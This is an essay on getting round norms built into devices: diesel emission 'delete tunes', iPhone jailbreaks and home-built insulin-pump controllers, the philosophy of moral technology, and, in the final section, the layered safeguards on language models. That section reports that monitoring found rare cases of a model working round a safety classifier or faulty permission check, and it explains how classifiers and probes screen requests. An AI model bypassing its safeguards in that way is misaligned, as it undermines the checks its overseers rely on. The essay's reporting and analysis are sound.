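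An owner who wants to remove a truck's emission controls generally has to change its software too. Companies sell "delete tunes", software files that let the engine run without the controls and keep the warning light off. They also sell straight pipes to replace the parts that clean the exhaust. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some owners want to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

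To estimate how many trucks had been altered, EPA's staff collected sales records from companies they had investigated. They counted one truck for each delete tune sold, since sellers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle. This gave 352,109 trucks from 2009 to 2019. Some records came from distributors who had handled only part of a product's sales, so the staff assumed that these distributors accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of the total and scaled up the figures to 557,478 trucks. That was about 15% of the pickups of that size that originally had emission controls.

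EPA projected that these trucks would emit about 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over the rest of their working lives, or roughly a ton each. In tests, trucks with all their controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much as before, depending on how the testers drove them. Trucks built with the newest type of catalyst made up 37% of the altered trucks but accounted for 58% of the extra nitrogen oxides.

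EPA added more than a third of the 557,478 trucks by scaling up its count, using rough guesses about market share. Some buyers may also never have installed their tunes, or may have later restored their trucks. But the count omits twelve product lines for which EPA had no sales figures, trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware, and every vehicle outside one weight range. EPA did not present it as a national estimate. In a podcast, EPA (2023) acknowledged that no one really knows how common tampering is and that the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

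*Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that many convicted mechanics say they were helping people who could not afford to repair their emission controls. But about half of the tampering in EPA's data took place by the time a truck was three years old. These ages are approximate, because EPA inferred them from sales dates and the model years that each tune fitted. Still, few trucks that new would have needed expensive repairs, and many of their owners were probably more interested in power or fuel economy.

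### Prosecuting the suppliers

The tunes in EPA's count came from only 28 manufacturers, so the agency could reach far more trucks by pursuing suppliers than by looking for owners. From 2020 to 2023 it made stopping defeat devices, the legal term for such products, a national enforcement priority. It concluded 189 cases in that time, with penalties of more than $61 million, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Seventeen of the cases were criminal and led to a total of 54 months in prison.

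These penalties were often small compared with the size of the business. In 2020 the law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each device. Guillén describes how Aaron Rudolf, who was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices, and his company faced $10 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, which is at most $40 per device. Another supplier, Barry Pierce, had a company that took in $14 million in 2018 and part of 2019. Pierce received four months in prison, and he and his retail businesses had to pay a $1 million fine.

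In January 2026 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors to drop criminal cases over defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* traces the legal argument for the order to an appeal by Tracy Coiteux, a repair-shop owner. Her lawyers argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain a truck's diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. EPA's career lawyers disagreed, arguing that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the limits in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. The government dropped the case before the appeal court settled the question.

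President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic, in November 2025 and nine more people, including Rudolf and Pierce, in July 2026. Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, had already obtained an early end to its probation and relief from its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented it.

Tampering is still illegal. The National Law Review points out that federal agencies can still seek civil penalties, that many states have their own bans, and that a later administration could prosecute offences up to five years old.

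Trump said the pardoned mechanics had been convicted of "fixing their car", but his own policy on repairs is narrower. The White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concludes that this adds little, because EPA has long allowed repairs that people have good reason to think will not worsen emissions. A mechanic may take out a filter either to repair it or to delete it, and these rules distinguish the two by the condition of the truck when it goes back on the road.

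The carmaker Volkswagen itself used a defeat device to get round the regulator. It programmed its diesel cars to control their emissions fully during official tests but not on the road. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

### Trucks that lose power

The newest type of catalyst works only with diesel exhaust fluid, which the driver has to buy and keep refilling. Truck makers program the engine to lose power when the fluid runs out, so that drivers won't let the tank run dry. Regulators call this an *inducement*. In Akrich and Latour's terms it is a re-inscription, because it builds into the truck a response to the driver's likely antiprogram.

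Truckers object that the system also fails drivers who follow the rule. *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers*, an article in Land Line, the magazine of an independent truckers' association, describes years of complaints about sudden shutdowns. Lewie Pugh, an executive of the association, told EPA in 2022 that his 2012 truck had been in for repairs more than his previous four trucks combined. For an owner in this position, a delete tune may be a way to get a reliable truck, so a measure meant to stop people driving with empty tanks can give them a reason to tamper.

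In August 2025 EPA urged makers to make the software less strict, and in July 2026 it proposed abolishing the loss of power altogether. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), submitted by the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other environmental groups, argues that this would encourage tampering. The change could also make tampering unnecessary for some drivers, who could just leave the tank empty. That would still be evasion, but EPA would have no supplier to prosecute.

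Assuming that 2% of heavy-duty vehicles ran without the fluid, the groups calculate that those vehicles would emit between 2.4 and 4.3 million extra tons of nitrogen oxides from 2027 to 2055. EPA made no estimate of its own. Fleets were still waiting for a final rule in November 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

### Jailbreaking phones

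The first iPhone, released in June 2007, ran only Apple's own software. A computer connected to it could reach only one part of its storage. Programmers call such a restricted area a *jail*, a term from Unix operating systems. Within weeks, hobbyists found a way out, which they called a *jailbreak*. The following year Apple opened the App Store, where owners could get other companies' programs. Apple checked each program first and usually kept 30% of the price. A jailbroken phone could also run programs that Apple had rejected or never seen.

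The restriction protected Apple's income but also protected owners from malicious software. In November 2009 a worm spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote-access program and left its default password unchanged. The worm replaced the phones' wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. A later worm used the same weakness to target customers of a Dutch bank.

As with delete tunes, a few skilled people developed the jailbreaks and many others used them, although the best-known jailbreaks were free. Jay Freeman ran Cydia, the main source of software for jailbroken phones. In February 2013 he counted nearly seven million devices in the first four days after a new jailbreak came out.

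Since 1998, US copyright law has forbidden people to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a phone's operating system. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption for jailbreaking. Apple opposed the exemption, suggesting that altered phones could be used to disrupt mobile-phone towers.

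The Librarian granted the exemption in July 2010. The Copyright Office had found that a jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. It also concluded that Apple's objections concerned its interests as the maker and distributor of a device, not as a copyright owner. Later rounds renewed the exemption and extended it to tablets and some other devices. The latest renewal, in October 2024, lasts until October 2027.

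The exemption covers owners who jailbreak their phones but not companies that sell the tools, because the Librarian has no power to exempt sellers. Owners who can't write a jailbreak themselves will therefore find the right hard to use without help that the law may still forbid others to give. Apple also doesn't have to leave its phones open to jailbreaking. Its updates have repeatedly closed the weaknesses that jailbreaks relied on, and public jailbreaks for current iPhones have become rare.

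Apple fought jailbreaking but adopted some of the features people had jailbroken their phones to get. In 2011 it hired Peter Hajas, who had written a notification program for jailbroken phones, and introduced a similar notification system that same year. Since March 2024 it has allowed other app stores on iPhones in the European Union, because EU competition rules require it to.

### Insulin pumps

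People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and some wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. By the early 2010s many patients also wore a sensor that measured their glucose every five minutes, but most pumps did not act on its readings, so patients had to check the sensor, work out the dose and enter it on the pump, day and night. Regulators had approved the devices for this use.

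In 2013 some patients and parents began connecting the devices themselves, under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". John Costik, whose young son had diabetes, wrote software that let him check the boy's glucose readings while at work. Dana Lewis was afraid of sleeping through her sensor's alarm, so she and Scott Leibrand built a louder one, then wrote a program that predicted her glucose levels. By the end of the year they had connected it to her pump, using work by Ben West on how certain pumps communicated. A small computer now read the sensor and adjusted her insulin every few minutes.

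Lewis and Leibrand published the design as OpenAPS in 2015 so that others could build their own. US regulators approved the first comparable commercial system in 2016. Nobody keeps a register of people using patient-built systems, but estimates in the early 2020s were of the order of ten thousand users worldwide.

The OpenAPS case is close to evasion because it left the pump's software unchanged and relied on a security weakness in some older models, which accepted radio commands from equipment their maker had not approved. It still counts as alteration because patients had changed the set of devices as a whole, so that it no longer required them to decide every dose. The change also took skill and lasted as long as the equipment did.

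Newer pumps did not have the weakness, so OpenAPS users looked for old ones second-hand. In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised systems after a patient using one received an insulin overdose. A month later the pump maker Medtronic recalled several older models because the same weakness could have let a stranger nearby send them commands.

The best evidence on how well such software works comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Mercedes Burnside and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. They randomly assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes to an open-source automated system or to a pump and sensor with which patients made their own dosing decisions. After 24 weeks they compared *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

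Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, time in range was 14 percentage points higher with the automated system, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

The trial was too small to rule out rare overdoses. It compared the dosing software that patients had written with manual dosing, not with a commercial automated system. It also used a new pump designed to take commands from a phone, so it did not test the old pumps on which many patients had run the software.

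In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which is based on Loop, an iPhone app that patients built. Tidepool, a non-profit, had prepared its FDA application partly with data from people already using the unauthorised app. In 2025 Sequel Med Tech began selling a pump called twiist that runs Tidepool's software.

The workaround had become a product with its own rules for users. The cleared version is for people aged six or older who have type 1 diabetes and a doctor's prescription, and who wear compatible devices. Users of the original app could change its code, and some people still build their own, but patients who use the cleared version must keep their settings within limits that Tidepool and the FDA agreed on.

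### Which alterations makers can adopt

The person who benefits from altering an insulin pump is usually also the one at risk, though parents accept the risk on behalf of young children. The owner of a jailbroken phone accepts a security risk for more choice of software, and Apple may lose some commission. The owner of a deleted truck gets the power or the savings, while people who live near the road breathe the exhaust and have no say. This difference in who bears the harm helps to explain why the law on diesel tampering was the harshest of the three.

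Federal prosecutors gave up the diesel cases in 2026, although the exhaust was as harmful as before. The convicted mechanics were identifiable people with businesses, and a senator asked for a pardon for one of them, Lake. People harmed by the exhaust can seldom tell which truck it came from, or even whether a truck made them ill.

Truck makers could not have adopted the delete tune even if they had wanted to, because they did not set the emission limits. They also had no way to build it into a diesel filter, whose only purpose is to clean the exhaust. Apple could have let in other app stores at any time, but it would have lost money and control, so it borrowed features and kept the restriction until a law forced it to relax the restriction in Europe. The pump makers needed a regulator's permission, but they and the patients both wanted steadier glucose. The patients objected only to how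 much of the work the pump left to them, so engineers could build their solution into the next pump without giving up its purpose.

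## Misuse, appropriation and justified resistance

Manufacturers tend to call any use their instructions rule out *misuse*. By that standard, a woman with diabetes who connects her insulin pump to a home-made controller misuses it, and so does a truck owner who removes a soot filter to get more power. Both have an antiprogram, as does a hotel guest who wants her room key at midnight, but few people would judge the three alike. Several writers on technology draw finer distinctions, some based on what users do to a device and others on where users stand in relation to its designers.

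### What users do to a device

Akrich (1998), in *Les utilisateurs, acteurs de l'innovation*, identifies four ways users intervene in finished products. She places them roughly along two axes: changes to the object and changes to its prescribed uses.

*Displacement* changes the range of an object's uses without greatly altering the object or destroying its original purpose. In a quick inquiry, Akrich found people who used hair dryers to dry glue, ease a stiff neck or fan embers, after which they cooled the dryer in the refrigerator so that the heat would not ruin it. She explains that such uses arise because designers build only part of a script into a device, such as the hair dryer's warm air, and leave the user to supply the rest, such as the hair.

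In *adaptation*, users modify the device to suit themselves or their surroundings without changing its main function. Someone who finds bending difficult may lengthen the handle of a tool. Some African villagers wanted to light their mosque with the French solar kit, which meant lengthening its cables.

In *extension*, users keep the device and its original uses largely unchanged but add to it so that it does more. French police stations received logbook software that left officers very little freedom, partly because its designer wanted better statistics on police work. Some police chiefs linked it to other programs and developed new indicators of how unsafe the public felt. They used these to plan patrols and to make their case to residents, and the method spread to other stations.

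In *diversion*, which Akrich calls *détournement*, users put a device to a purpose unrelated to the designer's scenario and make its earlier use impossible. Caribbean musicians cut oil drums in half and worked the metal until each drum could produce several notes, after which the drums could no longer store oil. Instrument makers now produce steel drums from materials that have no connection with oil.

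In many of Akrich's examples, the manufacturer apparently ends up copying its customers. Around 1992, staff at a Paris maternity hospital began giving babies their vitamin D with a plastic syringe, because the bottle's cup spilled easily and the vitamins left stains. Soon afterwards the bottles came with a small, syringe-like plunger. Akrich did not trace how the makers got the idea, but she thinks a link with the hospitals is a reasonable guess.

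Nobody had wanted to stop the hospital staff from using a syringe, so "antiprogram" is the wrong word for what they did. Akrich's four forms describe it better, but they do not distinguish users the designer never thought about from users the designer tried to keep out.

### Where the user stands

The historian Michel de Certeau distinguished strategies from tactics in *The Practice of Everyday Life*, first published in French in 1980. A *strategy* in his sense needs a place that the strategist controls, such as a factory or a city, from which to plan and manage other people. A *tactic* is a calculated action by someone who has no such place and must act in one that someone else controls. It depends on seizing the right moment, and its user cannot store up what it gains.

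One of his examples is *la perruque* ("the wig"), French slang for doing one's own work on the employer's time. A cabinetmaker who spends an hour or two on the workshop's lathe making furniture for his living room is officially at work and steals nothing of much value, but he is using the lathe for his own purposes.

The American anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger described a longer process in "Technological Dramas" (1992). It begins with *regularization*, in which the people behind a device design it to shift power, wealth or standing, and tell stories that make the new arrangement seem natural. People who lose out may respond with *adjustment*. They dispute what the device means, get hold of something that excluded them, or disable the part that controls them. In *reconstitution*, they go further and make a "counter-artifact", a rival device based on opposite values.

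Eglash (2004), in *Appropriating Technology*, uses the word *appropriation* only for cases where people outside the centres of social power make something of their own from professionals' technology or science. He distinguishes three degrees. *Reinterpretation* changes what a thing means, with little or no change in its use or structure, as when a graffiti writer's tag lays claim to a wall. *Adaptation* also changes the use, as when Bedouin in Egypt bought cassette players sold for listening to the majority's music and used them to record their own songs. *Reinvention* changes the structure as well. Latino mechanics connected cars' shock absorbers to electrically controlled air pumps, so that parts meant to smooth the ride made the car bounce.

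A user can also appropriate a device while using it as its maker intended. Eglash's example is the Kayapo of the Amazon, who used camcorders to film their protests against a dam. Sony had intended camcorders for making videos, so the Kayapo's antiprogram was against the dam rather than the camera. But Sony's engineers had pictured owners with a reliable electricity supply.

These writers describe different things, so a researcher can draw on several of them at once. Stenger and Coutant, for example, combined Akrich's forms with de Certeau's ideas to study how people appropriate Facebook. The combination also helps sort the cases of roads, trucks, phones and pumps.

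| Case | Form of intervention | Degree of appropriation | Tactic or strategy | Stage of the drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving round a speed cushion or a crossing arm | None of the four | None | Tactic | Usually none |
| Deleting a diesel truck's emission controls | Adaptation of the truck, but the end of the filter | Reinvention at most, and doubtful | Strategy for the supplier | Adjustment |
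| Jailbreaking a phone | Extension | Reinvention | Tactic for the owner, strategy for a rival store | Adjustment, then a counter-artifact |
| Connecting a pump to OpenAPS | Extension | Reinvention | Tactic at first | Reconstitution |

The driver at the crossing is using a tactic in de Certeau's sense. He takes advantage of a lane that somebody else controls, and has to do it again for the next train. Akrich's forms do not describe him, because he isn't using the arm for anything. De Certeau called tactics an art of the weak, but "weak" here means only lacking control over the place, so it can describe an impatient man in a large car as well as an underdog.

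The diesel case is harder to classify, because the result depends on whether the analyst considers the truck or the filter. A truck without its filter still pulls a trailer, so deleting the filter looks like an adaptation of the truck. The filter has lost its only purpose and gained no other, so it does not even qualify as a diversion. A seller of delete tunes would naturally talk about trucks and a regulator about filters, so the choice of object already gives some support to one side of the dispute.

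Eglash and Akrich also use the word "adaptation" differently. The Bedouin did not alter their cassette players, so what Eglash calls adaptation would be displacement in Akrich's terms.

Eglash's condition about social power is hard to apply to truck owners. Someone who can afford a new pickup isn't poor, but may feel powerless against a federal agency. Eglash allows for this by treating social power as having many dimensions, including money, political standing and religious authority. Suppliers who obtained presidential pardons had considerable political standing.

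The insulin case fits a pattern Akrich found elsewhere. She thinks users are especially likely to become the main innovators when they are few and the market does not meet their very specific needs. Dan Everard, an electronics engineer whose daughter had a disease that prevented her from ever walking, designed a powered wheelchair for children from the age of one. Existing chairs were suitable only for children over three. Like John Costik, Everard had the technical skill and knew as a parent what was missing.

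None of these classifications shows that a user is in the right. Eglash himself writes that appropriated technologies have no "inherent ethical advantage". Neo-Nazi groups, for example, are also outside the centres of scientific production, and they have adapted the internet to their purposes.

### The case for moral devices

Whether it is right to get round a built-in norm depends partly on whether anyone should have built it in. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis argued in 1995 that people should moralise devices as well as each other. A society could install turnstiles and water-saving shower heads instead of urging passengers to buy tickets and families to take shorter showers. The shower head saves water even when the user is thinking of something else, so nobody has to be persuaded again every morning.

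Verbeek took up the argument in "Materializing Morality" (2006). He thinks designers shape people's conduct whether they mean to or not, so they may as well do it carefully. In *Artifacts and Attachment*, he gives the example of a plastic coffee cup, whose script is "throw me away after use", even though its makers may never have meant to encourage waste.

Critics in the Netherlands objected that Achterhuis's proposal would take away people's freedom, and some thought it a threat to human dignity. Verbeek answers that laws limit freedom too. Hardly anyone minds that the law forbids murder, so he sees little reason to mind a speed bump that prevents speeding where children play. This is a good defence of the bump's aim but a weaker one of its method, since the bump slows every driver, including those with an excuse that a court might accept.

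Designers can also influence people without forcing them. Verbeek describes a couch that Sigrid Smits made for a Dutch designers' association that wants people to keep their belongings longer. She stitched a pattern into the velvet that appears only as the fabric wears, which gives owners a reason to keep an old couch, though they can still throw it out.

A more serious loss may be the chance to exercise moral judgment. Latour (2002), in *Morality and Technology*, describes a desk with three drawers, each of which opened only when the other two were completely shut. The maker had long since gone bankrupt, and Latour didn't know the reason for the rule or how to defeat it, so he complained and obeyed it twenty times a day for ten years. He admits that he follows no other moral law so strictly. Filing cabinets often have a similar lock to stop them tipping over, and perhaps the desk had it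 for the same reason. But obeying a rule for years doesn't teach a user the reason for it, and without knowing the reason he can't tell when the rule no longer applies.

One reply is that people have limited attention for moral questions and don't need to spend it on drawers and shower heads. Another is that technology creates occasions for judgment as well as removing them. In later work, Verbeek discusses ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which can show parents that a fetus may have a serious condition and so give them a decision that earlier generations never had to make. Both replies seem right, but neither helps someone who faces an unexplained rule in an unusual situation.

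Achterhuis's critics also accused him of technocracy, since engineers would settle questions that belong to elected politicians. Verbeek replies that designers will influence conduct anyway, so users and other affected people should take part in the design process. Taking part would have helped the households that received the lighting kit. But a company that chooses whom to consult can leave out the people most likely to object. An elected city council that votes for a speed bump has a better claim to obedience than the maker of Latour's desk.

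### Rules that nobody can break

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, worries about what he calls *technological management*, even when the rules it enforces were made democratically. People under an ordinary law know what they ought to do and can still do otherwise, but under technological management they can do only what the designers have left possible. He imagines a golf club whose members damage the greens with their carts. The club could appeal to members' consideration for others or punish offenders, or it could fit the carts with satellite positioning so that they stop before they reach a green.

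The greens benefit, but members who would have kept off them out of consideration can no longer show that consideration. Brownsword thinks a moral community needs its members to be able to do the right thing for the right reason, which requires some opportunity to do the wrong thing. Designs that make an act impossible also prevent civil disobedience, in which people have often drawn attention to an unjust law by breaking it openly and accepting the penalty.

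A fair reply is that nobody needs the freedom to put a hand in a running industrial press. Brownsword accepts much of this. He is less troubled by technological management that prevents accidents than by technological management that replaces the criminal law, where people's reasons for obeying matter more. A sceptic might add that few devices are as hard to defeat as his golf carts, since drivers get round crossing arms and tenants can defeat a Berlin key.

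The second reply depends on the quality of the engineering, which improves over time. American owners can still legally jailbreak their phones, but Apple's updates have largely taken away their practical ability to do so. A company can therefore use design to remove a freedom that officials deliberately granted, without asking them.

### Benches nobody can lie on

Some norms are aimed at particular people. In *Callous Objects* (2017), the American philosopher Robert Rosenberger examines designs that keep homeless people from using public spaces, such as benches with dividers, spikes on ledges, and rubbish bins that nobody can reach into. People can sit or sleep on an ordinary bench, but a divider leaves room only for sitting. In Akrich's terms, sleeping on a bench is a displacement, no more destructive than drying glue with a hair dryer. The city has redesigned the bench to prevent it.

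Somebody who only wants to sit on a bench may never notice the divider that stops people lying down, or may take it for an armrest. Rosenberger thinks this is part of the harm. The design moves homeless people out of sight, and passers-by who might have objected see an ordinary bench.

Defenders of such benches point out that armrests help older people to stand up, and that someone sleeping on a bench leaves no room for anyone else. These reasons may fully explain a single armrest. They are less convincing where a city has also put spikes on ledges and banned sleeping outdoors, since spikes do not help older people. Rosenberger wants people to judge each design alongside nearby designs and the laws that support it. A homeless man who lays a board across the dividers gets round a norm that leaves him nowhere to lie down, but he also deprives other people of a seat for the night.

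### Four questions about a circumvention

These arguments suggest four questions about someone who gets round a built-in norm: who had the authority to set the norm, who bears the harm, whether there was another remedy, and whether the act is open or concealed.

The question of authority comes from the dispute over technocracy. People have more reason to obey a norm if they had some say in it, or if the body that set it must answer to them. Ownership also gives some authority. A hotel manager may make rules about his keys without a vote, though only for guests. Authority can also be limited to certain matters, so a company's right to decide what it sells does not automatically extend to what customers do with the product at home.

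Harm matters because the people harmed may not have consented to the risk. Verbeek's comparison of the speed bump with the law against murder is persuasive because both protect someone other than the person they restrain. When the only person at risk is an adult who understands the danger, the norm needs a different justification. Following a norm can also cause harm, so a fair comparison has to include what happens to people who comply.

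One way to respond to Brownsword's worry without approving every violation is to ask whether users had another remedy. If they can appeal, get an exemption, buy a different product or campaign for a change within a reasonable time, they have less need to break the rule. How long is reasonable depends on what they suffer while they wait. A remedy can also be partial, and a user who then disables more of the device than the problem requires has gone further than the excuse covers.

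Openness is the least decisive of the four. People who act openly let others check their reasons and copy or correct what they do, and they give the designers a chance to respond. Concealment often means that someone expects to lose the argument, but it can also mean that they have little power and fear an unfair penalty. A homeless man, for example, might wait until the police have gone before he lies down. Concealment counts more against a company than against someone with nowhere to sleep, and it counts most when it hides a danger from the people exposed to it.

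### A pump and a pickup

Someone who gets round a device's norms could be a woman with type 1 diabetes who connected her own insulin pump to an automated controller in 2014, or a man who has a shop remove the emission controls from his new diesel pickup to get more power.

Regulators had the authority to decide which pumps a company could sell and what it could claim for them. They have much less authority over what an adult does with her own pump at home, and the pump's maker has even less. An agency set the pickup's emission limits under a law passed by Congress, whose members the owner could vote for. He may think the limits are too strict, but their origin is about as democratic as a built-in norm's can be.

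The woman bears the risk of a faulty dose herself, and without the controller she is in danger every night she sleeps through an alarm. But the pickup's exhaust harms people who have not agreed to it.

In 2014 she could not buy a comparable system, and if she had waited for one, she would have had to work out her own doses for two more years. The pickup's owner could have bought a more powerful truck or done without the extra power.

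The designers of OpenAPS published their work, so doctors, regulators and other patients could examine it. A delete tune, by contrast, keeps a truck's warning light off, so a later buyer may not learn from the dashboard that the emissions controls are gone.

The patient has the better case on all four questions, and she seems justified while the pickup's owner does not. Her case was strongest before 2016. Once an approved system was on sale, someone who could get it and found it suited her had less reason to run her own, although the risk was still mostly hers to take. A parent who makes the same choice for a small child needs a stronger reason, because the child can't consent.

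The answers are less clear for a trucker who always fills the fluid tank but whose engine keeps losing power because of a faulty sensor. The emission limits have the same authority over him, and a full delete would do the same harm to other people. But he has tried to follow the rule, and repeated repairs have not helped. EPA did eventually act on truckers' complaints, but he had to earn a living in the meantime. If he could disable only the loss of power and leave the catalyst working, he would have a good excuse for doing that, but not for removing the catalyst as well.

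Other people may weigh the answers differently, but they would at least know which answer they disagreed about. Someone who strongly values obeying the law might condemn the trucker's smaller alteration, and a libertarian might excuse the pickup's owner if it gave off little exhaust.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

The pump and the pickup look much the same when described as programs of action. The pump's program is "let the patient decide each dose", and the patient's antiprogram is "let my controller decide". The truck's program is "clean the exhaust before releasing it", and its owner's antiprogram is "release it as it is". As with the hotel key, an analyst can swap the labels. This description loses the difference between the cases because neither label indicates who had authority or who gets hurt.

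An actor-network theorist could fairly object that this description is too thin. A fuller one would include the neighbours, whose program is to breathe clean air, and the members of Congress who acted on their behalf. Including them helps, since an analyst who leaves out the neighbours can't ask what they suffer. But it only makes the list of conflicting programs longer. The vocabulary still gives no reason to rank them by caring more about a neighbour's lungs than about a driver's acceleration.

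It may even make responsibility harder to assign. In Latour's account of a person with a gun, as Verbeek summarises it, an angry man's program "take revenge" may become "shoot that person" because a gun is within reach. The action then belongs to the man and the gun together, and responsibility for it should be shared between them. This is a sensible account of causes, because without the gun there might have been only a shouting match, but it is hard to use for assigning blame, since a court can't punish a gun or a software file. A judge deciding whether the supplier, the mechanic or the truck's owner should pay the fine needs other standards, such as what each of them knew and could have refused to do.

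Latour later conceded that he had exaggerated somewhat in his writing on moral devices when he described the "tragic dilemmas" of a seat belt, and he blamed sociologists' contempt for material things. He also accepted the sociologist Louis Quéré's criticism that using words such as "duty" and "authorise" about objects does not give the objects moral standing.

Latour's new account treats technology and morality as two ways of dealing with the same things. Technology works by detours. Someone who wants to drive a nail needs a hammer, which depends on a mine, a forest and a factory, but he forgets these once the hammer is in his hand. The detour often changes the aim too. Latour remarks that communities install traffic-calming devices for an innocent purpose and end up with disputes that lead to France's highest administrative court or to the hospital.

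Latour sees morality as reopening questions that technology has closed. When a smooth routine has reduced things and people to mere means, morality involves asking what they were for apart from their use to somebody else. He extends this even to the oak that supplied the hammer's handle. In practice, he says, moral concern today amounts to keeping technical arrangements reversible, and he finds it in recycling, in products that people can trace to their origin, and in the demand that officials account for their choices.

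Reversibility is a useful standard for judging workarounds, and the concepts of program and antiprogram don't include it. A council can remove a speed bump, and a patient can disconnect her controller and go back to working out her own doses. A truck's owner can refit the filter but can't recover the exhaust already released. The standard also counts against some norms, such as a lock whose maker has gone bankrupt, leaving nobody to appeal to.

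Even so, whether a rule can be reversed does not settle who is right. An unjust rule may be easy to reverse, and a good one, such as a decision to close a dangerous mine, may be meant to be permanent. Latour ends his essay by leaving the question to politics, and his example shows why. Fifty years earlier, he writes, the French state could treat villages as a means to the national interest, but now it had to approach their mayors politely before it could even set up a laboratory to study rock for storing nuclear waste. The villagers got a hearing, but whether they would be right to block the road to the site depends on how safe the storage is, who else would have to take the waste, and whether anyone had listened when they objected.

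## How norms are built into a language model, and how well they hold

A company that offers a language model to the public puts its rules in several places: documents for customers, the model itself, text that the model receives before a user's first message, and separate programs that check the conversation. Developers call these *layers* and expect each to catch some of what the others miss.

| Layer | What the company writes | Material | Whom or what it addresses |
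|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbidden uses, and conditions for risky ones | Terms of service | Customers |
| Written principles | How the model should behave | A public document | The model and the people who train it |
| Safety training | Example conversations and ratings of answers | The numbers inside the model | The model |
| Operator instructions | Rules for one product | Text at the start of each conversation | The model |
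| Safety classifiers | Kinds of content to block | A separate trained program | Whatever goes into or comes out of the model |
| Account monitoring | Signs of misuse | Records of past use | Account holders |
| Tiered access | Who may use which version | A list of approved users | People and organisations that apply |

### From the policy to the weights

A usage policy works much like the notice in Latour's hotel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists prohibited uses in its policy and sets extra requirements for some other risky uses. The policy can't stop anyone from typing a forbidden request, but it sets out what customers may do and gives the company grounds for closing an account.

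Anthropic has a *constitution*, which describes the values it wants its models to act on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. Neither document affects a model until the company trains the model to follow it.

A model gets most of its abilities from learning to continue a huge amount of text. The developer then trains it on example conversations and on ratings. In a common method, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request, and a training program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers of that kind more likely. *Safety training* is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and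 Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company tested them, mentions crowd workers who compare answers, check them for safety and try to provoke bad ones. The finished model contains no list of rules that an engineer could read or edit.

An *operator* is a business that builds a product on the model. It can add a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes, while changing the model's weights takes another round of training. Anthropic is the operator of its own website, claude.ai, and its September system card gives some idea of how much the website's system prompt helps. Testers sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the website's, so the number of harmful responses per 1,000 requests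 fell from about 53 to about 5.

The instructions in the system prompt also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic graded answers to the harmful requests strictly, counting some as failures because they included practical detail, even though they discouraged the user. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public version.

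A *safety classifier* is a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks some of it. Fable 5.1 screens for cyberattacks in two stages. A small program called a *probe* checks the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes on anything that seems related to hacking. A second language model then helps to decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

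The company monitors past conversations for patterns of misuse, which can also reveal misbehaviour by the model. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model had worked round a safety classifier or a faulty permission check to finish a user's task. These cases and some related behaviour made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

Tiered access helps separate legitimate users from criminals when the other layers can't easily do so. Security specialists test a company's defences by doing much of what a criminal would do, but with the company's permission. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic explains that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier's only evidence is the conversation, in which anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore aims to block such work in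 the public version until it has better ways to limit such work to people it has checked.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement, calls them "the same underlying model". The system card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that the two share "identical model weights".

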